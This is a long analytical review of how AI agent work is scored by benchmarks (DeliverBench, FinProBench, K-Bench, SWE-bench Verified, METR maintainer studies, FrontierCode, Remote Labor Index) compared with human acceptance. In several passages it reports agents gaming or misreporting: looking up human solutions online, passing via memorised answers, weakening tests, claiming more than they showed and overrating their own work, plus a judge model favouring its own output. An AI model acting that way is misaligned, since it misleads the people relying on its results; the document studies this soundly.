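Intermediate scores can also understate the quality of the finished work. In a forensic accounting project, Claude Opus 5 failed to submit a required workbook and got zero for that subtask. It noticed the omission during the next subtask and rebuilt the workbook with its 3,327 transactions, so a client who saw only the finished package would not have known it had been missing. Its final score of 84.1 was the best on that project.

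*DeliverBench* is small, with one reported result for each system on each project. Experts checked the judge's decisions about one system's work on three projects, and agreed with 446 of the 478. The benchmark's makers chose the 90-point threshold, and no client decided whether to accept any of the packages.

### FinProBench: parity or a blunt rubric?

A human baseline can make scores like these easier to interpret. In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) graded professionals' documents alongside the work of three agents. They collected 1,723 documents from China's financial industry and used a language model to extract the standards that recur in at least 60% of the documents analysed for a given role. For example, research reports on shares always have a section on risks. Four language models used these rubrics to grade work on 20 tasks. The human documents averaged 73.7 out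 of 100, compared with 70.3 for Codex, 70.2 for Qoder and 69.6 for Claude Code.

The agents may really be almost as good as the professionals. GDPval's experts had already preferred a model's work, or called it a tie, in most comparisons of self-contained tasks. But the agents and professionals here were compared on only 20 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the human average (68.5 to 78.9) overlaps with all three agents' intervals. The data are compatible with no gap or a gap of several points.

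The rubric may also be a poor measure of quality. Its criteria describe a type of document in general, so they can't check most of the facts about a particular company or fund. Wang and colleagues also had more specific rubrics for each task, but they had derived these from the human-written document, which made a human win almost automatic. Leaving these rubrics out of the comparison was sensible, but it made the comparison somewhat less sensitive to errors. Work by practising professionals earns only 74% of the points, so some of the criteria probably cover things that clients don't need.

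The average also hides differences a client might care about. The human documents led on data accuracy and compliance, while Qoder led on analytical depth and risk disclosure.

Wang and colleagues report that the judges agreed on 89.5% of criterion decisions. This shows that the judges understood the criteria in the same way, but the criteria could still be wrong, and no independent practitioner reviewed the results. On this evidence, it seems at least as likely that the rubric missed differences in quality as that the AI and human documents were equally good. One test would be to plant serious errors in the human documents and measure how far their scores fall under the general rubric.

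### Points in the wrong places

Even specific criteria can mislead if the points are badly distributed. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for GDPval tasks and half for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A panel voted on whether each criterion was essential to its task. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points.

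The panel consisted of five expert personas played by GPT-5.5, so the result shows only that the rubric writers and a language model disagreed about what matters, and the rubric writers may have been right. Another finding, which depends less on the panel, is that a response could on average fail the lowest-weighted essential criterion and keep 95% of the points.

Artificial Analysis shows an example in which Gemini 3.5 Flash answered a question about which form of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, goes with a particular gene mutation. The response met 90.9% of the criteria, consistent with missing one of eleven equally weighted criteria, but it failed the task because the benchmark requires all of them.

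Aich and colleagues list other rubric flaws, including missing criteria, duplicated criteria, vague wording and criteria that an agent can satisfy without doing the work well. When they deliberately damaged good rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, it was right 56.7% of the time. A simple statistical classifier that used measurements of the rubric was right 75.0% of the time, though it could compare each damaged rubric with the original. Developers therefore can't count on a model to find the problem in a rubric.

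### The same work with a score and a verdict

Two benchmarks from 2026 give each deliverable both a graded score and an accept-or-reject verdict. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, three agents each wrote reports for 70 consulting tasks, many with deliberate traps such as a footnote that contradicts the main text. A former consultant marked each report from 0 to 3 on five criteria, and each task also has about 15 yes-or-no checks on specific facts and calculations. The graded score weights the checks and the expert's average mark equally, but drops to zero if any criterion gets a zero. A report is accepted only if it has no zeros, averages at least 2.5 from the expert, and passes at least 80% of the checks.

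OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the highest graded score, 61.4 out of 100, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 52.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 38.5. Their acceptance rates were 15.7%, 12.9% and 12.9%. o3 scored 23 points higher than Claude but had only two more reports accepted, 11 against 9. The scores differed so much mainly because 29 of Claude's 70 reports had at least one zero, against 7 of o3's. That difference matters to a developer, but a client would have rejected most of the reports without a zero as well. For 45 of the 70 tasks, none of the three agents produced an acceptable report.

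The higher-scoring of two reports can be the one that fails the acceptance rule. A report that passes every check but has an average expert rating of 2.4 scores 90 and is rejected, while one that passes 13 of 15 checks and has an average rating of 2.6 scores 87 and is accepted.

Errors clustered in certain tasks on this benchmark too. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 58.2% of the checks on average and passed all of them on 14.3% of tasks. If its results on each check were independent, it would pass every check on a 15-check task only about three times in 10,000.

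The other benchmark, *K-Bench*, uses requests from real users. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the opening messages of 178 sessions on K-Dense Web, a commercial AI service for scientists, in August 2026. Three LLM judges opened the files from each run and scored the work from 0 to 10, where 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept it with minor edits. They also judged whether the user would be satisfied without any follow-up. The average score over all 1,602 runs was about 6.0, and in 40.1% of runs at least two of the three judges said the user would be satisfied.

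GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 8.04, but Claude Opus 5, which averaged 7.62, did better on expected user satisfaction. In 75% of cases, a majority of judges expected Claude Opus 5 to satisfy the user, compared with 71% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The choice of judge made a bigger difference. The strictest, GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted that the user would be satisfied in 22.2% of runs, and the most lenient, Qwen3.8 Max, in 48.9%. Yet the three judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order. LLM judges therefore seem dependable for ranking models but poor at measuring how much of a model's work is good enough. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under test, and after an adjustment for its general strictness, its scores still favoured its own work by 0.83 points. No human scored the runs, so it isn't known which judge comes closest to a scientist's standard.

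| Benchmark and agent | Average graded score | Share passing | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *APEX-Agents* (January 2026), Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5% of criteria | 24.0% | Meets every criterion |
| Consulting benchmark (2026), o3-deep-research | 61.4 of 100 | 15.7% | No zeros, expert average of 2.5, 80% of checks |
| Consulting benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.6 of 100 | 12.9% | Same |
| Consulting benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.5 of 100 | 12.9% | Same |
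| *DeliverBench* subtasks (November 2026), Claude Opus 5 | 79.8 of 100 | 50.0% | Scores at least 90 |
| K-Bench (August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.04 of 10 | 71% | Most judges expect no follow-up |
| K-Bench, Claude Opus 5 | 7.62 of 10 | 75% | Same |

An agent's average graded score does not determine its pass rate. Claude Opus 5 averaged just under 80% of the available points on two benchmarks, but its pass rate was 50% on one and 75% on the other. The benchmarks have different tasks and different pass thresholds, which their makers chose. Neither pass rate records clients' decisions, because the consulting benchmark applies a cut-off to the same grades and K-Bench uses a language model's guess about the user.

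### The case for rubrics

The most obvious argument for rubrics is that they save money and experts' time. Brueckner and colleagues paid about $997 for 4,806 assessments, or 21 cents each, while a single GDPval comparison took more than an hour of an expert's time. Somebody still has to write the rubrics, but Wang and colleagues estimate that sharing criteria between tasks in the same occupation cuts that work from about four hours per task to 35 minutes.

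Rubrics also make grading more repeatable. The judge in *APEX-Agents* matched experts on 98.5% of criteria, while GDPval's experts agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons. These figures measure different things, and the gap is partly because rubric criteria can be easier to judge, such as whether a ratio equals 23.41. In K-Bench, where the criteria are broader, pairs of judges were within a point of each other 91% of the time on communication. Agreement was lowest, at 60%, on scientific accuracy, which requires knowledge of the subject.

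The strongest argument, in my view of the evidence above, would be diagnosis.

A rubric can help a developer locate what was wrong with rejected work. In K-Bench, all nine models scored higher on communication than on scientific accuracy. The judges' most common complaint, in 31.4% of assessments, was that the agent had claimed more than it had shown, and 47.9% of runs ended without any output file. Each of these findings suggests a different fix. *APEX-Agents* adds that partial credit is useful for training models as well as for testing them.

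Critics object that partial credit rewards work nobody would buy. In *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, Dunham (2026) quotes Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who worked on the Remote Labor Index and gives the example of a beautiful window design with the wrong dimensions.

The usual reply is that the fault lies in the scoring rule, which makers can change while keeping the rubric. Several benchmarks described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* take this approach. One on office software gives partial credit for completed objectives but scores a task zero if the agent breaks something it should have left alone. Another, AA-Briefcase, combines a rubric with direct comparisons of the deliverables' analysis and presentation, to address the complaint that work can meet every criterion and still look amateurish.

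These changes help only with failures that somebody has anticipated. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, now checks every deliverable against the source documents and gives no credit to one that contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets all the criteria. Benchmark makers also still have to decide what score makes a deliverable acceptable. Basing that threshold on evidence would require people who commission such work to accept or reject the same deliverables that are scored with the rubric. *DeliverBench*, FinProBench and K-Bench all lack those decisions.

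## The same code judged by tests and by maintainers

In open-source software, some evaluators have asked reviewers whether they would accept code that automated tests had already scored. The rubric benchmarks lack this evidence. It allows the cleanest comparison of the two standards because the task and the attempt stay fixed.

### Pull requests and SWE-bench Verified

A contributor to an open-source project usually proposes a change as a pull request, which contains edits to the code (a patch) and an explanation. Maintainers read it, often ask for changes, and then merge it into the project's main code or turn it down. Most large projects also use continuous integration, which automatically runs the project's tests on every pull request and checks for formatting errors.

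SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a benchmark built from this history. Each problem pairs an issue (a report of a fault or a request for a feature) with the pull request that resolved it, which also supplies the tests. Many of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a problem. The 500 that remained, from 12 Python projects, make up SWE-bench Verified.

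*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists faults that a patch can have and still pass the tests, including duplicated logic, fragile assumptions and poor error handling.

### The pilot: 18 issues

METR first compared the two standards in August 2025, to explain why experienced developers in one of its earlier trials had worked more slowly with AI although models were doing well on coding benchmarks. It took 18 issues from two projects in that trial, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own developers had needed 20 minutes to four hours per issue, and 1.3 hours on average.

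Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues with a basic scaffold and without seeing the tests. Its patches passed all the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR discarded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood, although four had passed all the tests. They recorded five types of failure.

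| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of these problems, and one in five had all of them. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole job.

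Most of the faults were small. One issue required a function that cuts a section out of a string without splitting an emoji. The agent's version passed 26 tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human one. But the agent had written more code than it needed, overlooked an existing function that did part of the job, and didn't include adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that the repairs would take 15 minutes.

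Problems outside the core function were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed. If this pattern holds generally, a model could get much better at passing tests without producing more mergeable code, but four passing patches are far too few to establish that. The two projects are also large and mature, with stricter rules on documentation and formatting than most paid programming work must meet. The reviewers were METR's own staff, who knew that an AI had written the code.

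### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For a larger study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and agents pass the tests on those 95 about as often as on the full set.

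The patches came from runs that Epoch AI had already made with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest model, contributed 30 of the passing patches, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest, contributed 63. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged.

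The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when each issue was open. METR didn't tell them who or what had written a patch. They reviewed the patches in waves, with no issue appearing twice in the same wave, and didn't become stricter or more lenient when an issue came up again. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to something they could merge. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly.

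Two of the rules favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches, and it told the maintainers not to object to missing tests, which had been a fault in all four passing patches in the pilot. The changes were also much smaller. The human patches in this sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the pilot.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

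The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches (about 32), although their own projects had merged all of them. On average, they thought a human patch was 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about details on which maintainers differ.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by this human baseline:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of AI patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

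If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. The adjustment leaves test scores unchanged because all the human patches pass the tests.

The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards (standard error 2.7). These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that the maintainers accepted its patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. A patch that passed the tests therefore had roughly a 40% chance of acceptance, or 58% after the adjustment.

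Dividing by 68% gives the right answer if maintainers reject good AI patches exactly as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accept one bad patch in ten, about 51% of test-passing patches deserve merging, not 58%, so the adjustment overstates the agents' success. It could also understate their success, because the human patches are already part of the projects and a maintainer who recognised one might have approved it more readily, which would make the 68% baseline too high.

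The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 54% and 80%. That would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

Fussiness about details seems to explain only part of the gap. In another check, METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The agents' unadjusted success rate by this measure was still 23.8 percentage points below their test pass rate.

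### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch failed to fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or it was poorly written, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Tests are supposed to catch all of these problems except poor writing, so some of the rejected patches had passed only because the tests were incomplete.

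The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't work properly. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many issues where the older model had failed the tests, it produced a working patch whose only serious fault was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

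The acceptance rate therefore did not capture some of the progress. A client who repairs rejected work would have saved time by moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, because badly written code that works is usually quicker to fix than code that doesn't.

The gap also varied between projects. After the adjustment, it was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since one person reviewed all the pytest patches, there is no way to tell whether pytest has higher standards or its reviewer was unusually strict. Either way, subtracting 24 points from another coding score would be a poor way to estimate how much of the code a particular project would merge.

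### Is the gap widening?

METR also fitted trend lines to the five models by release date. The test pass rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Without GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened by more than 20 points a year for Sphinx and pytest but seems to have narrowed for scikit-learn. METR calls all this weak evidence, which seems right.

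The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further and argued that acceptance hadn't improved at all for more than a year. It compared three possible trends, which were a flat line, a single step up in late 2024, and METR's rising line. It fitted each trend with one model left out at a time and measured how well the trend predicted that model. The flat line predicted best.

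The margin was tiny, though. The squared errors of 0.0100 for the flat line and 0.0129 for the rising one correspond to typical misses of about 10 and 11 percentage points. With only five models, the flat line could easily have had the smaller error by chance. The models also came from two companies and different price levels, so their order of release is a rough measure of progress at best. The data neither confirm nor rule out steady improvement in acceptance.

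### First drafts, old issues and old models

The agents had no chance to revise, so the study compared their first drafts with human work that was mostly in its final version. METR therefore says its results do not show a limit on what agents can do, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the remaining quality problems. In the pilot, it noted that many faults would need only a short reminder to fix, such as telling the agent that it had forgotten the documentation.

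The review was also not fully realistic. Continuous integration doesn't work on historical copies of a project, so the maintainers had no automatic checks and had to trust METR's assurance that the patches had passed tests. It isn't clear whether this raised or lowered the acceptance rate. A maintainer might have rejected a patch for formatting that a tool would normally correct, or accepted one with a fault that the project's own checks would have caught. Studying agents' pull requests in live projects, where they go through ordinary review, avoids this problem, but the set of issues is then no longer fixed.

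All the patches came from a single scaffold, which tended to produce lower scores than the models' developers reported. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade to the scaffold in February 2026, after the runs that METR used. METR guesses that a better scaffold would raise test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates by about the same amount, but nobody has checked.

The study's biggest limitation is now the age of its models. None is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24-point gap and the time horizons METR calculated from these results describe agents at least a year behind the current ones.

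### Good patches that fail the tests

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject, so the unadjusted acceptance rate could not be higher than the test pass rate. To see how often good patches fail the tests, METR had its maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. The maintainers would have merged a failed patch for only one of the 27 issues, and correcting for this changed the results very little.

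OpenAI seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

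The two findings are more compatible than they look. OpenAI's 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult problems it audited, which comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. METR's result of one in 27 comes from a small, non-random sample, and even for a random sample of that size the margin of error would reach 19%. The two organisations also measured different things. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a problem's tests could reject correct code, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, some of which would have failed review for other reasons even with fairer tests.

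OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the answers during training. SWE-bench takes its problems from public code that many AI developers train on. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short extract of the problem's description, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled another problem's description and fix from the problem's ID alone.

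Contamination can help a model pass even an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django, the web framework, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it was in a model's training data.

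Memorised answers probably don't explain METR's gap. A model that reproduced the human patch would pass the tests, and the maintainers would presumably accept its patch about as often as the human one. But a model that had memorised only a name the tests require could pass with code the maintainers would still reject, so memorisation may have widened the gap somewhat.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. An automated review with human supervision classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate panel of engineers put the figure at 34.1%. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little.

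According to OpenAI, some tests are too strict and others too lenient because the issues, patches and tests were written for people working together, often over a long discussion. The tests check one particular solution, and the issue description leaves out what those people already knew.

### Rubrics as a cheaper reviewer

Maintainers' time is scarce, so a rubric that predicted their verdicts would be useful. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each project and write a rubric for the issue. The criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3, cover whether a patch changes only what the fix needs, whether it meets the issue description, whether the agent cheated or weakened existing tests, and whether the code should run correctly. GPT-5 then scored patches against the rubric without running any code.

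The rubric scores mostly matched the test results. Among patches that the small open model Qwen3-32B wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a randomly chosen patch that passed the tests had an 88.6% chance of scoring higher on the rubric than a randomly chosen one that failed. Passing patches typically scored between 0.85 and 1, while the scores of failing patches varied widely and were often around 0.4 or 0.5.

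Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, and had GPT-5 judge whether each of the rubric's criticisms was useful. It rated 54% as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause of the fault or failed to handle unusual inputs. The other 46% were redundant, demanded one particular solution or conflicted with the description. So a low rubric score is a reason to look again at a patch that passes the tests, but a poor reason to reject it. GPT-5 judged the criticisms using the human patch and the tests as a reference, and no maintainer took part, so it's unclear how many of the useful criticisms would have stopped a merge.

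The rubrics did help to choose between attempts. When Qwen3-32B made 16 attempts at each issue, picking one at random solved 22.6% of the issues, while picking the one with the highest rubric score solved 40.6%. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have solved 51.4%. METR's agents submitted only one attempt, which is another reason to expect that a client could get better work from the same models.

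### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's study with models from 2026. The nearest successor is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells coding agents. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). They separated the criteria that would block a merge from those that wouldn't. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score over the whole rubric.

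In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The low score that Cognition emphasises comes from tasks it selected for their difficulty. If all three figures come from the same runs, the model scored about 87% on the easiest 50, so it met most of the maintainers' requirements on those tasks.

A blocking criterion can catch a problem that a test would miss. In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program still prints the same text, so a test of its output would pass. The maintainer would block the patch because a later change to the new function might affect only the first line of these warnings.

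FrontierCode doesn't measure the gap that METR measured, because its blocking criteria include correctness tests and the June results don't separate patches that failed those tests from patches that worked but broke another rule. The results also include no human baseline, which matters because METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of human patches. The scores are already dated. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that a later version gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online, and that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

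*SWE-Gate* (2026) comes closer to METR's design, because it applies two sets of tests to the same repair. One set checks that the code works, and the other checks requirements that maintainers raised when they reviewed the original change, such as compatibility with older versions. The grading should therefore be cheap to repeat for every new model, but it can only cover requirements precise enough to put in a test.

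Other studies have reached conflicting results on whether test-passing patches are getting better. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) compared such patches with the human solutions and counted a difference in behaviour only if two language models both reported one. About a third of the patches differed in standard behaviour and about a third in unusual cases, and these differences were more common in patches from newer models. But a difference isn't always a mistake. In METR's pilot, one agent's function returned a value where the human version returned nothing, and the instructions didn't settle which was right.

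*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) offers more favourable evidence from 6,728 test-passing patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified. The models had solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of the problems they attempted. For each patch, the researchers undid one block of changes at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

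The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. Of the extra edits, 61% were tests and 13% were documentation, both of which METR's pilot had found lacking, so most of them may not be the verbosity that METR's maintainers complained about. On average, 88.7% of the blocks of code in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in the developers' patches. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more.

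The agents' own tests were fairly good as well. When the researchers planted small bugs in the patched code, those tests caught 68.1% of them. The projects' existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's tests caught 77.1%.

These results suggest that some of the faults that METR's two studies found have become less common. They don't show that maintainers would merge the patches, since Goel and colleagues measured whether code was necessary, not whether it was readable or followed the project's conventions. The comparison with developers also depends on the method. A stricter check also counts a block as needed if it has the same effect on the program's behaviour as the developer's patch. Under that check, the agents went from 2.3 points ahead of the developers to 4.5 points behind, though it favours the developers because their own code is the reference.

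Models with higher test scores didn't write tidier code in this study either. Across the 18 models, the share of problems solved had almost no correlation with the share of their code that was needed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages, the models that solved more problems tended to leave more unneeded code.

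## Work judged as a client or an employer would judge it

Maintainers can judge a patch partly by their project's written rules on formatting and documentation. A client who commissions an animation or a ring rarely has such rules and may recognise good work only when they see it. Two tests try to capture how a client or an employer would judge the work. In the Remote Labor Index, trained evaluators stand in for the clients of past freelance projects. In the Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI tests agents on work it needs itself and judges the results as the employer.

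### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and the data company Scale AI released the index in October 2025. Mazeika and colleagues took their categories of work from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had earned an average of about $23,000 on the site, and bought samples of their past work. They started with 550 samples and removed projects that required conversation with the client, depended on a team, or produced files that an evaluator couldn't view in a web browser. The final set has 240 projects, some of them from other sources, in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including animation, 3D modelling, architecture, audio production and data analysis.

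The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects, the largest of which took 450 hours, raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The average length is close to the average for 275 ordinary Upwork jobs that Mazeika and colleagues sampled, and about four times the average for GDPval. The freelancers themselves reported nearly all the times and prices, and some of the prices are estimates of what the work would cost to recreate.

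Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the human deliverable. One brief asks for 3D models of a new pair of earbuds and five short animations showing the silicone tips and the replaceable battery. Another asks for a casual web game in which players merge falling objects, with music, sound effects and a total file size under 5 MB. Freelancers, rather than clients, supplied the briefs. Mazeika and colleagues put them into a standard format, keeping the client's wording where they could, and checked that each contained everything needed to do the work.

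They first tried a separate rubric for each project, but the rubrics missed too much in work such as design, so they asked evaluators for a holistic judgement instead. An evaluator reads the brief, studies the human deliverable, opens the AI's files and chooses one of three ratings:

1. The AI deliverable satisfies the brief less well than the human one, or is of much lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
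2. It satisfies the brief as well as the human one, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the human one.

Three evaluators rate each deliverable independently and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3.

The "reasonable client" standard is meant to keep evaluators' personal tastes out of the verdict. Evaluators were also trained not to penalise the AI for small flaws or a missing minor component if the freelancer's work had similar ones. They could spend up to 20 minutes on each comparison but took 11.4 on average, partly because they could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable.

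### Why evaluators rejected the work

Developers can't learn what to fix from a single verdict, so evaluators also wrote down their reasons. Mazeika and colleagues grouped the reasons from about 400 evaluations of the launch agents' work into four kinds of failure.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
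| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some of these faults would be obvious to anyone, such as empty files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. A script or a short rubric could have caught most of these. The largest group of faults would have been harder to catch this way. It included childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs, and web games that worked but looked amateurish. Inconsistency was a particular problem when agents used image generators. For example, a house might look different from one view to the next.

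The shares add up to 113.7%, so few deliverables had more than one recorded problem. The records probably understate how often problems occurred together, since an evaluator who had found a corrupted file had no need to look for other problems.

The few successes at launch were mostly in audio, images, writing and data. Agents separated vocals from a backing track, made sound effects for a retro video game, and designed Halloween advertisements for a food company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built an acceptable interactive dashboard of world happiness scores, a job done almost entirely by writing code.

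A ring design project from the index shows how later agents fail. The client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut (rectangular) stone and wanted the same ring with a marquise cut, which is pointed at both ends. The client asked for a new 3D model and photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold. In mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier agents had. But the prongs holding the stone had a crude rounded shape that a professional would not have left, and the work was not good enough to accept. The ring could still have received nearly full marks on a rubric that checked the cut of the stone, the two colours of gold and the file formats.

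### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best score has risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year.

| Results published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | about 50 |
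| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 |

Mazeika and colleagues organised the grading for the launch results, and Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, ran the human grading for the mid-2026 ones. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, which differs from the current figure by less than one project. The November scores come from Anthropic's announcement of the new model, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Scale's evaluators presumably graded the November results too, since Scale handles requests to evaluate new models and, with the Center for AI Safety, keeps 230 of the projects private.

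Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by five projects, which could easily be chance. At launch, all six agents scored between 0.8% and 2.5%, or between two and six projects, so their order was close to arbitrary. The rise from 15.8% to 41.3% is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of projects. To detect progress among agents that failed almost every project, Mazeika and colleagues also showed evaluators pairs of AI deliverables and asked which was closer to acceptance. Newer models generally did better in these comparisons, even when clients would have rejected both deliverables.

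The automation rate counts a $50 job and a $5,000 job equally. At launch, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 of the total of about $144,000, or 1.2%. For all six agents, the share of the total value completed was less than half the share of projects completed. But later results show no fall in success as projects get longer, so the successes weren't simply the quick jobs.

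### Better models or a better set-up?

Part of the rise comes from giving agents more time, more money and better tools. At launch, agents spent an average of $2.34 per project and never more than $30, and one of the scaffolds stopped after an hour by default. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when the work needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the companies' own coding tools, and added the ability to see the screen, click and type. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

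The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic. The first agent does the work, and the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises until the critic accepts the work or the money runs out. The Center found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. It reports that the critic improves results, but doesn't say by how much.

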